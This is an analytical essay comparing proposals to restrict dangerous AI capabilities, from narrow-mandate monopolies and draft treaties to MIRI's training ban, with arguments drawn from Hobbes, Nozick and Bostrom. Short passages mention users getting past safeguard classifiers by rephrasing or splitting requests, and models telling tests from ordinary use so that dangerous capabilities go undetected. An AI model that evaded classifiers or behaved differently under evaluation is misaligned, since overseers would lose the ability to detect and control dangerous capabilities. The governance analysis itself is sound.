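# Monopolies limited to the most dangerous AI capabilities

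## What a monopoly limited to dangerous capabilities would be

A narrow-mandate monopoly gives one body exclusive control over a short list of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities and leaves all other AI to anyone who wants to build or use it. A capability is dangerous if it could cause mass harm or shift power decisively to somebody. A written mandate lists these capabilities and sets out what the body may do about them. Such monopolies exist only as proposals today. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, argues in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* for an international project with sole rights to large training runs aimed at automating AI research or engineering pathogens, while companies go on building the rest.

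### Six features

Proposals that share this outline can still differ in nearly everything that would matter to a member state or a company. Six features define a specific arrangement.

- Which capabilities it covers. The line between these and everything else is the capability boundary, and the field moves underneath it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that the leading models of one year are outdated and widely available the next.
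- Who holds it: a company, a government agency or an international organisation. Ho and colleagues mention two nuclear precedents for an international holder, the Atomic Development Authority that diplomats discussed after the Second World War and the fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- When it ends. A sunset clause closes the monopoly on a set date or condition unless somebody renews it.
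- Who reviews it, which could be a court, a legislature, a panel of outside scientists, or nobody except the holder.
- Who may leave. Exit means being able to withdraw and still meet one's needs elsewhere, so a formal right to walk away from the only supplier is worth little.
- What access others get to the good uses of a capability they may not own. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, formally owns the enriched uranium in its members' civil reactors and leaves the use of it to the operators.

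A short list makes the monopoly narrow at first. Whether it stays narrow and whether outsiders can accept it depend on the other five.

Several better-known arrangements resemble this one but differ in who may hold the listed capabilities and in what happens to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

| Arrangement | Who may hold the listed capabilities | Who may build other frontier models |
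|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody | Anyone |
| Licensing | Every developer that meets the conditions | Anyone |
| Narrow-mandate monopoly | One body | Anyone |
| Monopoly on all frontier AI | One body | The same body only |

A ban on building AI that finds software flaws would also stop people from using it to repair them. Licensing would allow such repairs, but every licence adds another place from which the capability can leak.

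A monopoly limited to dangerous capabilities is most likely to be confused with a monopoly on all frontier AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure facility as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium for everyone else. Specialised AI would stay open under their plan, which can make it sound narrow. But a company outside MAGIC could build a program that detects tumours, but not a top general assistant. Under a narrow mandate, it could build both, as long as the assistant lacked dangerous capabilities such as designing pathogens.

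### How developers build and test AI

Whether anyone can meet that proviso depends on how AI gets its abilities. Today's leading systems are general-purpose, so one model translates, writes software and answers questions about chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make such a model. In pre-training, they show it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its internal units. A second stage, post-training, refines the model, partly by rewarding good answers. Engineers don't write in the skills one by one, and a developer who wants a model that writes working code gets one that can also help write malicious code.

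A model's weights are the strengths of its connections, stored as numbers in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. These open-weight models help researchers and small firms that can't afford to train a leading system, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But nobody can recall the models after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

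Regulators who want a measure of a training run usually reach for the amount of arithmetic in it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb among engineers allows six operations for every weight and every token (a word or a piece of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of text would then need about

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

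which is just over the limit of 10²⁴ that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023. A legal trigger of this sort is a FLOP threshold. Its great attraction is that a regulator can apply it before the run begins, and cloud providers already track the size of the runs they host.

A training-compute threshold is a crude proxy for danger. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Some of that decline comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the FLOP count, but some comes from better algorithms, which let an equally capable model fall below a fixed threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time, but that doesn't help with gains from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, which a count of pre-training operations misses. The *International AI Safety Report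 2026* says these account for a growing share of recent gains. The number of operations also doesn't show whether a model is built for pathogen design or translation.

Capability tests measure a model's abilities directly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found that nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add protections. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rates a model's biological skill as High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The rating becomes Critical if, among other things, the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the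 Critical level in cybersecurity, and that the company would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

Tests need a model to test, so they come late even when developers run them part-way through training. They can also mislead. Laws and treaties restrict research on real weapons, so researchers often measure how much a model helps with harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Models have also become better at distinguishing a test from ordinary use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

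A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens for hazardous requests and blocks them or sends them to a weaker model. The main model is still able to answer these requests, and users sometimes get past the classifier by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps.

### The four capabilities

Proposals and company policies list much the same dangerous capabilities. METR found that the most common concerns in the twelve policies were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Its table of what each policy covers has no separate entry for code-breaking, which became urgent only in 2026. A mandate that fixed its list in 2025 would have left out something governments worried about a year later, but if anyone could easily extend the list, the mandate would hardly be narrow.

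Finding and exploiting software flaws is the capability with the most evidence behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The danger is cheap attacks on things people depend on. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for such attacks, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Software owners can use the same capability to find flaws and fix them before an attacker exploits them. The signatories wrote, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), that AI is already helping defenders repair weaknesses that had accumulated for years.

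In biology and chemistry, the fear is that a model could give would-be poisoners and bioterrorists the expertise most of them lack. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It is uncertain how much this adds to the danger, because a novice still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and then carry out difficult procedures. The same skills can also be useful in medicine. Anthropic found in 2026 that its strongest Claude models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, though it had not trained them for the task. Such predictions help in designing gene therapies and could also help in designing dangerous viruses.

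Code-breaking means finding mathematical shortcuts through the encryption that protects payments, messages and state secrets. Encryption relies on problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product can be beyond any computer. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US National Security Agency that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Cryptographers also attack encryption and related schemes to find out which ones they can trust. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers, using Claude, had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, with no effect on any system in production.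 The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing was nearly ideal, because the internet is only now moving to new algorithms and people will have more reason to trust those that survive (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added the condition that AI does not undermine all the hard problems at once.

Automated AI research, in which AI does the research and engineering that produces better AI, differs somewhat from the other three capabilities because it doesn't kill anyone directly. The worry is that it could bring on every other capability faster than governments can respond, and turn one developer's small lead into a decisive one. Its good uses are just as broad, because a system that can run machine-learning experiments can run them on medical models or on ways to make AI safer. It also overlaps with ordinary programming, so it is probably the hardest of the four to confine to a monopoly.

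### Where the boundary can run

Anyone who wants to restrict such capabilities to a few actors can set the limit at four points between the data centre and the public.

The earliest stage at which a rule can apply is the training run. In Forethought's version, the monopoly covers a run only if it exceeds a FLOP threshold and is meant to produce a listed capability, so a company could still train an enormous model for cancer screening. Only a rule at this stage can stop a capability from coming into existence. The weakness of this version is that a developer can disguise a run's purpose more easily than its size.

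After training, the holder of a monopoly must guard the model's weights. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include commitments to protect weights from theft. But a developer can acquire some of a stronger model's ability without stealing its weights, by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. Keeping the capability exclusive therefore also requires supervising the people who are allowed to query the model.

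One way to limit a monopoly to dangerous capabilities is to control who can use them. Under this method, called trusted access, a developer releases a restricted capability only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. Trusted access lets the public use nearly all of the model's capabilities, but it depends entirely on the safeguard classifiers and the vetting.

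The last case is the publication of findings. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. This secrecy gives people time to replace the encryption, which may be all that anyone needs from it, but it can't give one holder lasting control. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so locking away a machine would not stop others from finding them. The two companies had already found some independently, and both accept that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from similar discoveries.

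### Hobbes and the common power

The argument for placing dangerous powers under one authority is much older than AI. Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that without government no one is strong enough to be safe from the others. Each person is the only judge of what self-preservation requires, and so has reason to strike first at neighbours who may be planning the same. Promises do not help, because whoever keeps one has no assurance that the other side will. People escape this condition by agreeing with one another to obey a common authority. They need a "visible power to keep them in awe", which The Great Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of Hobbes* explains as a reminder of what their contract was for and a threat of punishment for breaking it. Hobbes held that this authority must be neither divided nor limited, and Stanford Encyclopedia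 of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* explains why. If several bodies share the powers of government and disagree, government stalls or civil war follows. If the authority has limits, somebody must judge whether it has overstepped them. If that judge's power is also limited, the same dispute can arise about the judge, and if it is unlimited, the judge is the new sovereign. Hobbes added that sovereigns have no common power above them, and so live among one another as people would without government.

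Governments that fear each other's AI are sovereigns in exactly that position, and few of them would accept a master on Hobbes's terms. Hobbes would have said that they can't create a common power and limit it to the few things that would be deadly without it. Many countries have since lived peacefully with courts and divided powers, which counts against him, though those countries had police and armies behind their courts and an international body might not. His regress also has a close counterpart here. Somebody must decide whether a strong new programming model counts as automated AI research, and whoever makes the final decision determines how large the monopoly is.

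## The case for a monopoly with a narrow mandate

A final authority of the kind Hobbes described is less frightening when it has less to decide. In a proposal for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill tries to limit what such an authority would control. Earlier plans for an international project, including his own, mostly put every frontier training run inside it. He objects that this holds back the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous. He would restrict only the dangerous ones, leave ordinary ones alone and subsidise those that help people cope with the others.

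### A test of size and aim

The project's monopoly covers only training runs that are both above a FLOP threshold and aimed at a listed capability. MacAskill's list includes AI research, pathogen design, chip design and other potentially catastrophic technologies. Small runs are exempt whatever their aim, so only a handful of companies need to be watched.

MacAskill ranks automated AI research above the other capabilities on the list because he expects it to determine how quickly the rest develop. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI sooner. Each doubling would then take less time than the last, whereas exponential growth doubles at fixed intervals. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Four doublings then take 22.5 months instead of 48.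 The worries about governments being overtaken and about a decisive lead both follow from that speed. MacAskill adds that developers could move quickly from systems that are easy to control to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might be very hard to control.

The case for monopolising AI research therefore depends heavily on how strong this feedback is, and MacAskill has become less sure of its strength. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he is now more hesitant about an international project because he gives more weight than before to the possibility that an acceleration driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. If so, the case for monopolising AI research would be considerably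 weaker, but the case for monopolising pathogen design would barely change.

MacAskill describes two ways to implement the rule. Under a permission system, a company must apply before any run above the threshold. It gets approval if the project trusts it, it accepts oversight, and it agrees not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Under a prohibition, companies don't need to apply, but building a system above the threshold that meaningfully improves that automation is a crime. MacAskill says the permission system is more restrictive but less risky.

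The two versions also differ in how they treat companies that develop a forbidden capability by accident. A company that sets out to build a good programming assistant may end up with a capable AI researcher, and under the prohibition it would have unintentionally committed an offence. This is likely to happen often, since developers don't add skills to a model one at a time. A permission system could catch the problem earlier, because MacAskill would let the project audit a model's capabilities at regular intervals during training, or place its own supervisors inside the company.

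He thinks companies would have little reason to cheat. Auditors or whistleblowers would probably expose them, the penalties could include prison or a ban on training more models, and companies could still make plenty of money from AI that can't do AI research. For the same reason, he doesn't think the law needs an exact definition of the forbidden capabilities. Financial fraud, for example, is illegal even though no statute can specify every condition under which it occurs.

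The comparison with fraud holds for the wording of the rule. A vague offence can deter, since a company near the line can't know on which side a court will put it. But much of fraud law applies after the event, when a court can order the money back, and an economy can survive some fraud. A single successful breach of MacAskill's rule might start the acceleration the rule exists to prevent, which favours requiring permission in advance over banning the research and punishing breaches afterwards. And unlike fraud prosecutors, who don't run banks, MacAskill's project would do the research it forbids to the companies it audits, and a vague boundary would give it a lot of discretion.

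The other half of the proposal is for governments to speed up some uses of AI. MacAskill suggests forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, teaching, and finding trades or treaties that leave all sides better off. Governments could pay for these with grants, prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before it exists. Human thinking will not speed up along with AI, so decision-makers would need such tools to keep up. This half of the proposal also makes the restriction easier to accept, because companies outside the project keep a profitable business, and countries outside it get most of what AI offers and have less reason to race. Some tools are useful even when a rival has them too, such as AI that helps the US and its adversary find a treaty that benefits them both.

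MacAskill concedes that the list may miss a capability that turns out to be dangerous, and that third parties may turn a permitted model into a prohibited one, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). He allows that these problems may prove too hard, and in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) he is uncertain whether the approach is technically feasible at all. He argues that the helpful capabilities could still be worth a little more risk from the dangerous ones. Whether they are depends on how much risk is added, which he doesn't estimate.

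### The draft treaty

A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), contains a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later, and companies could buy shares. The project would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than there would otherwise be, and eventually build superintelligence.

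The draft's monopoly begins at 10²⁷ FLOP. A model with a trillion weights would reach that threshold after training on about 170 trillion tokens of text, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Under the permission system, members may train a model above the threshold only with the project's approval and under oversight to check whether the model is acquiring the ability to automate AI research. The clause names no other capability, but the draft does not limit the project's reasons for refusing approval.

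MacAskill's summary of the plan and his treaty text disagree on several points that decide how narrow the monopoly is and who controls it.

| | Summary | Treaty text |
|---|---|---|
| Training outside the project | Members ban all frontier runs | Members may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP with approval and oversight |
| Major decisions | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Two-thirds of votes |
| Model weights | Encrypted and split among the founders | No provision |
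| Kill switches in data centres | Leaders of every founding member have access | No provision |

Under the summary's version of the training rule, the project would be a monopoly on all frontier AI, which MacAskill argues against in his other note. Some inconsistency is to be expected, because he introduces both notes as work in progress from a line of research he doesn't plan to continue, and he warns that the specifics of the treaty are almost certainly off.

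Countries that stay outside could be "in good standing" if they have not attacked members and have verifiably not trained above the trigger without permission. They would receive part of the profits, access to the models the project makes available, the right to trade in new products developed by AI, and a fair share of any resources that AI makes valuable. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that lose their good standing would lose all AI-related trade. However, the right to buy frontier chips is listed only as a benefit of membership, so a country in good standing could be allowed to train a large model for medicine but be unable to buy the chips to do it.

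The arrangement is meant to be temporary. Members would make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, much as the original Intelsat replaced its interim agreements in 1973. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived. The deadline obliges members to negotiate a successor, but the draft doesn't specify what happens if they fail to agree, so it's unclear whether the temporary arrangement would then end.

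### What the US could decide alone

Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. The US would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority and major ones two-thirds.

Suppose the members vote on whether to release a model's weights, which is a major decision. The draft doesn't divide the 15% among the eight smaller founders, so let each hold 1.875%. The UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand side with the US, and the four chip-industry countries vote against. The supporters then have

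52 + (4 × 1.875) = 59.5%

and need 66.7%. If they find another 7.2 points among the later members and the countries in good standing, the release passes under the treaty text. It still fails under the summary, where six of the nine founders must agree and only five have done so.

With 52% of the shares, the US can block any proposal and pass any ordinary decision alone. If every share counts, it needs another 14.7 points for a major decision. But if unsold shares and shares held by companies are excluded, the US could start with 52/77, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass a major decision alone. Only the summary's requirement of founders' consent would prevent this, so its omission from the treaty text matters a great deal.

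Under the treaty text, the major decisions are the choice of AI company, the constraints on the values that developers give the AI, the deployment of models, the good standing of non-members, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. The list includes neither changes to the 10²⁷ trigger, which the draft leaves to the project, nor approval of a particular company's training run. On the plainest reading, the US alone could lower the trigger and bring more of the industry under the monopoly. That would make the US the final judge of how far the monopoly extends, and Hobbes expected the final judge to be the real sovereign.

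MacAskill acknowledges that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI", and he thinks the US would not join on worse terms. The other founders would get a say in a few important decisions, which he considers better than having no say in a purely American project.

To protect that say, the summary adds physical safeguards. The project would encrypt the weights, if this is technically feasible, so that nobody could read them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. One method MacAskill mentions is Shamir's secret sharing, which can hide the key to the encrypted file in a curve. For six founders out of nine, the designer picks a random polynomial of degree five,

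f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where k is the key, and gives each founder one point on it. Any six points determine the curve and therefore k. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders together learn nothing. (In practice the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.)

This protects weights in storage. But somebody normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and half of the project's computing power would be in the US. The kill switches would let the other founders shut down the data centres if the US seized them after creating AGI. MacAskill grants that the US plausibly wouldn't accept this. He offers a milder variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. Without some such mechanism, the other founders would have to trust the strongest member to keep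 respecting their votes when it least needed to.

### Nozick's price for a prohibition

Neither note explains what gives anyone the right to forbid research that might turn out to be harmless. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) addresses a similar question about the state. Nozick imagines people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them, until one agency dominates the territory. A few independents still punish wrongdoers themselves, some by methods so unreliable that they could easily punish the innocent. The agency wants to stop these independents, although any one of them might never harm an innocent person.

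Nozick holds that a ban on merely risky acts is permissible if those who gain security from it compensate the people it puts at a disadvantage. One of his examples is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. If taxis would cost $5,000 a year and a car would have cost $3,000, the others owe $2,000 (the figures are illustrative). They don't owe compensation for every loss. A manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones gets nothing, because losing one's best option is not a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. Someone with no other way to earn a living might have a claim.

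An AI company that is barred from automating AI research but can sell nearly everything else is like the manufacturer, so on this principle MacAskill's project would probably owe it no compensation. A country that can no longer keep up with its neighbours' defences is more like one of the independents, who can't protect themselves once the agency has banned their methods. Nozick thinks the cheapest way to compensate the independents is to protect them, and the draft treaty's promises about sovereignty and access to models look like compensation of this kind. But the members could withdraw these benefits by a two-thirds vote, and Nozick thinks the ban is permissible only if the independents are compensated.

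Nozick's argument doesn't establish a right to a monopoly. The agency may suppress methods that are unreliable, or that nobody knows to be reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that it can't honestly justify acting against independents whose methods are about as safe as its own. A developer that could show its safeguards were as good as the project's would therefore have to be allowed to continue, as under a licensing system. Nozick also denies that a group can acquire rights that its members lacked as individuals, so when many people's acts are dangerous only in total, no one is entitled to choose who may continue. His agency becomes the only effective enforcer because it is the strongest, and it claims no right that others don't have. Countries that sign a treaty can bind themselves to a sole holder, but on this view they can't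 bind countries that don't sign.

Nozick also asks whether a dominant agency may forbid people to join a rival because the rival might grow stronger, which is a different question from whether it may stop unreliable punishments. MacAskill's fear that a small lead in AI research could become decisive is largely a fear of rivals growing stronger. The compensation principle, which deals with risky methods, doesn't by itself justify a ban based on that fear.

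Even the limited licence is poorly supported. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Nozick's argument needs rights that others may override if they compensate the owner, but later in the same book he returns to rights that nobody may override without the owner's consent. Competition would not restrain his monopoly, and he doesn't mention constitutional limits. So he helps explain how a monopoly could begin without wronging anyone, but says very little about how to keep it narrow.

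### Bostrom's black ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom starts with the danger of new technologies and then asks what institutions could contain it. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because they need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If they had needed only a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery, a few people in every million could have ruined the world's cities.

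Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing grave crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and some people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

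Pathogen design could become a black ball like Bostrom's example of a nuclear weapon made with glass and a battery, since one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Automated AI research is closer to another of his types, in which powerful actors have incentives to do something disastrous. He mentions a race to superintelligence in which the leader must either launch a system before it is safe or give up the lead to somebody more reckless. A monopolist would not face that choice, as long as it really had no rivals.

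Bostrom's argument favours acting early, because treaties and monitoring systems take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. His argument also allows for measures in one field at a time. For instance, governments could leave DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers that sell it as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. This is about as close as he comes to a narrow mandate, and it involves several providers rather than a monopoly.

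Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance without judging whether they would be good on balance, and he admits that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. His case for policing covers acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Making a plague is one, but automating AI research is an ordinary commercial ambition, so a ban on it would have to rely on his separate argument for international control of dangerous races. That argument doesn't depend on who exercises the control. Under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower imposing its will in an emergency would be enough, so it gives no reason to prefer MacAskill's nine founders to the US alone.

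Bostrom warns that measures limited to particular fields would protect against only some of the technologies that could destroy civilisation, and perhaps only for a time. Anyone who accepts that such technologies may be waiting to be discovered, and doubts that people can tell in advance which capabilities are dangerous, has a reason to want a much wider mandate than MacAskill's.

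## The case for controlling all frontier development instead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies how superintelligence could go wrong, has drafted a treaty with a much wider mandate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable in general, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

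On this view, a narrow mandate is too weak because it lets the monopoly holder do the most dangerous research, which would be unsafe however careful the holder was. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about an unstoppable superintelligence that pursues goals nobody gave it. They believe that no one knows how to prevent this, and that an international body would know no more about it than a company does. A monopoly on automated AI research might therefore end the race and still produce such a superintelligence.

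They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey measures opinion, and even a firm 10% would show only that governments should do something drastic. Justifying a mandate over all frontier training also requires believing that nobody can identify the dangerous capabilities in time.

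### The limits in MIRI's draft

| Limit | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored training | Above 10²² FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Further training of existing models | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Chip clusters | More than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent | Owners must keep the chips in declared, monitored facilities |

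The ban starts at 10²⁴ training operations, a thousandth of the 10²⁷ trigger in Forethought's draft treaty. It would have covered models that already existed when Scher and colleagues wrote, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They set the threshold low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

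The limit on chips is there to make the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, using low-precision arithmetic, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a run of 10²² takes

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. A run of 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, which is two years. Somebody with one undeclared cluster could therefore slip past the monitored threshold but would find it very slow to reach the ban. Ten hidden clusters that worked together without loss would need only ten weeks, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into training a model across scattered machines.

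New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect little trouble locating data centres with 10,000 chips or more, but they think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, and the limit they propose is 16.

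### Why the draft counts operations

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but they count training operations instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. MacAskill's auditors would test a model during training and stop it if a forbidden ability appeared, but MIRI's researchers think this leaves too little margin for error. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police its use as well as the training of its successors. Inspectors can limit chips to running old models by connecting them with slow cables, since training needs much faster links. But they would find it far harder to tell whether a model that is running normally is helping somebody design a better one.

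This is a good argument for stopping early, but it now creates a problem for the draft. The draft treats existing models leniently because, in August 2025, they were judged unable to do much to advance superintelligence. A coalition that signed today would have to make that judgement again about much stronger models. If it reached a different conclusion, it would have to restrict the use of AI that people already have, which the draft was meant to avoid.

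A cap on training also fails if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. After three years, a run would need only 1/27 as many, so inspectors who wanted the same assurance would have to watch for clusters equivalent to about 0.6 of an H100 instead of 16 H100s. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the inspectors would be looking for anyone with two to six ordinary PCs. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

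The draft would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on distributed training, and on designing or making better AI chips. Officials would classify this research as either controlled, which they would monitor, or banned, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

The limit on research is probably the hardest to enforce. Scher and colleagues are encouraged that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers could cover most of them. But people can develop ideas without a visible warehouse or power line, and as AI gets better at research, a secret project will need fewer people who might reveal it.

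### One developer, or one owner of the chips

MIRI's draft has no monopolist because nobody may build the forbidden systems, whereas the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have had one. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC's single laboratory to start with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, redesign them until they were provably safe, and only then make them more capable. If the laboratory could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait. *Taking control* (2023) paired the laboratory with a global cap on computing so that it could do this work without rivals close behind.

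The proposal then depends on whether the laboratory would actually stop. The cap removes the commercial pressure to continue, but ambition and political pressure from member states would remain, and nobody outside the laboratory would have models good enough to check its safety claims. Hausenloy and colleagues also warned that if the laboratory found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model and the method leaked, it could make the largest models far more powerful. By June 2026 one of the three, Miotti, was campaigning for a prohibition. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Such a treaty wouldn't rule out a consortium for safer work, but it puts the ban first.

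Another plan from 2026 would give an international body control over most of the world's frontier computing power, for running models as well as training them. The body would gather the chips at a few monitored sites, develop safe models there and let states use them for approved purposes. The reasoning is that a cap on training leaves states free to compete in how they use AI, and that the winners may be those that remove people from military and political decisions fastest. As a check on the body, a minority of its members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips. The sites would also be far from cities, so that a state could destroy them as a last resort without killing many people.

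Control over the running of models would be a much larger power than MAGIC's, because the body could see and block nearly everything people do with advanced AI. Its monopoly would also expand as better algorithms made the same abilities possible with less computing power. The off-switch protects members against a dangerous project, but it doesn't help a country whose request for computing power the body has quietly refused.

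### A boundary by kind of system

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes basing the limit on a combination of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks), and intelligence (doing them well). A system that matches or exceeds the most capable people in all three could replace people outright, and Aguirre thinks nobody could control one that went far beyond them. He would "close the gates" to such systems and build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very strong in one or two of the properties but not all three.

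His proposed measures are less absolute than the slogan. They include hard caps on the computing used to train and run AI, strict liability for harm caused by systems that combine the three properties, and extensive safety guarantees before anyone develops the most dangerous ones. Nobody can give such guarantees today, so the effect for now would be close to a ban.

The boundaries come apart when one applies them to particular systems. The sizes below are only illustrative.

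| System | MacAskill's draft treaty | MIRI's draft | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small specialist model for designing pathogens, 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Exempt because of its size | Exempt because of its size | Lighter rules, because it is narrow |
| Cancer-screening model, 10²⁵ FLOP | Open to anyone | Banned unless officials make an exception | Lighter rules, because it is narrow |
| General assistant that acts only on request, 10²⁶ FLOP | Open to anyone | Banned | Allowed within his computing caps |
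| General system that does AI research unsupervised, 10²⁸ FLOP | International project only | Banned | Closed until its developer can guarantee safety |

All three would allow the small pathogen model, so a wider mandate over general AI would not replace rules on biology. Aguirre's line works best for the assistant, because it allows a useful product that MIRI would forbid. But a developer can easily cross that line after training, by adding software that turns an assistant that waits for requests into an agent that acts alone. An inspector who counted only training operations would not detect the change.

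### Hobbes on ends and means

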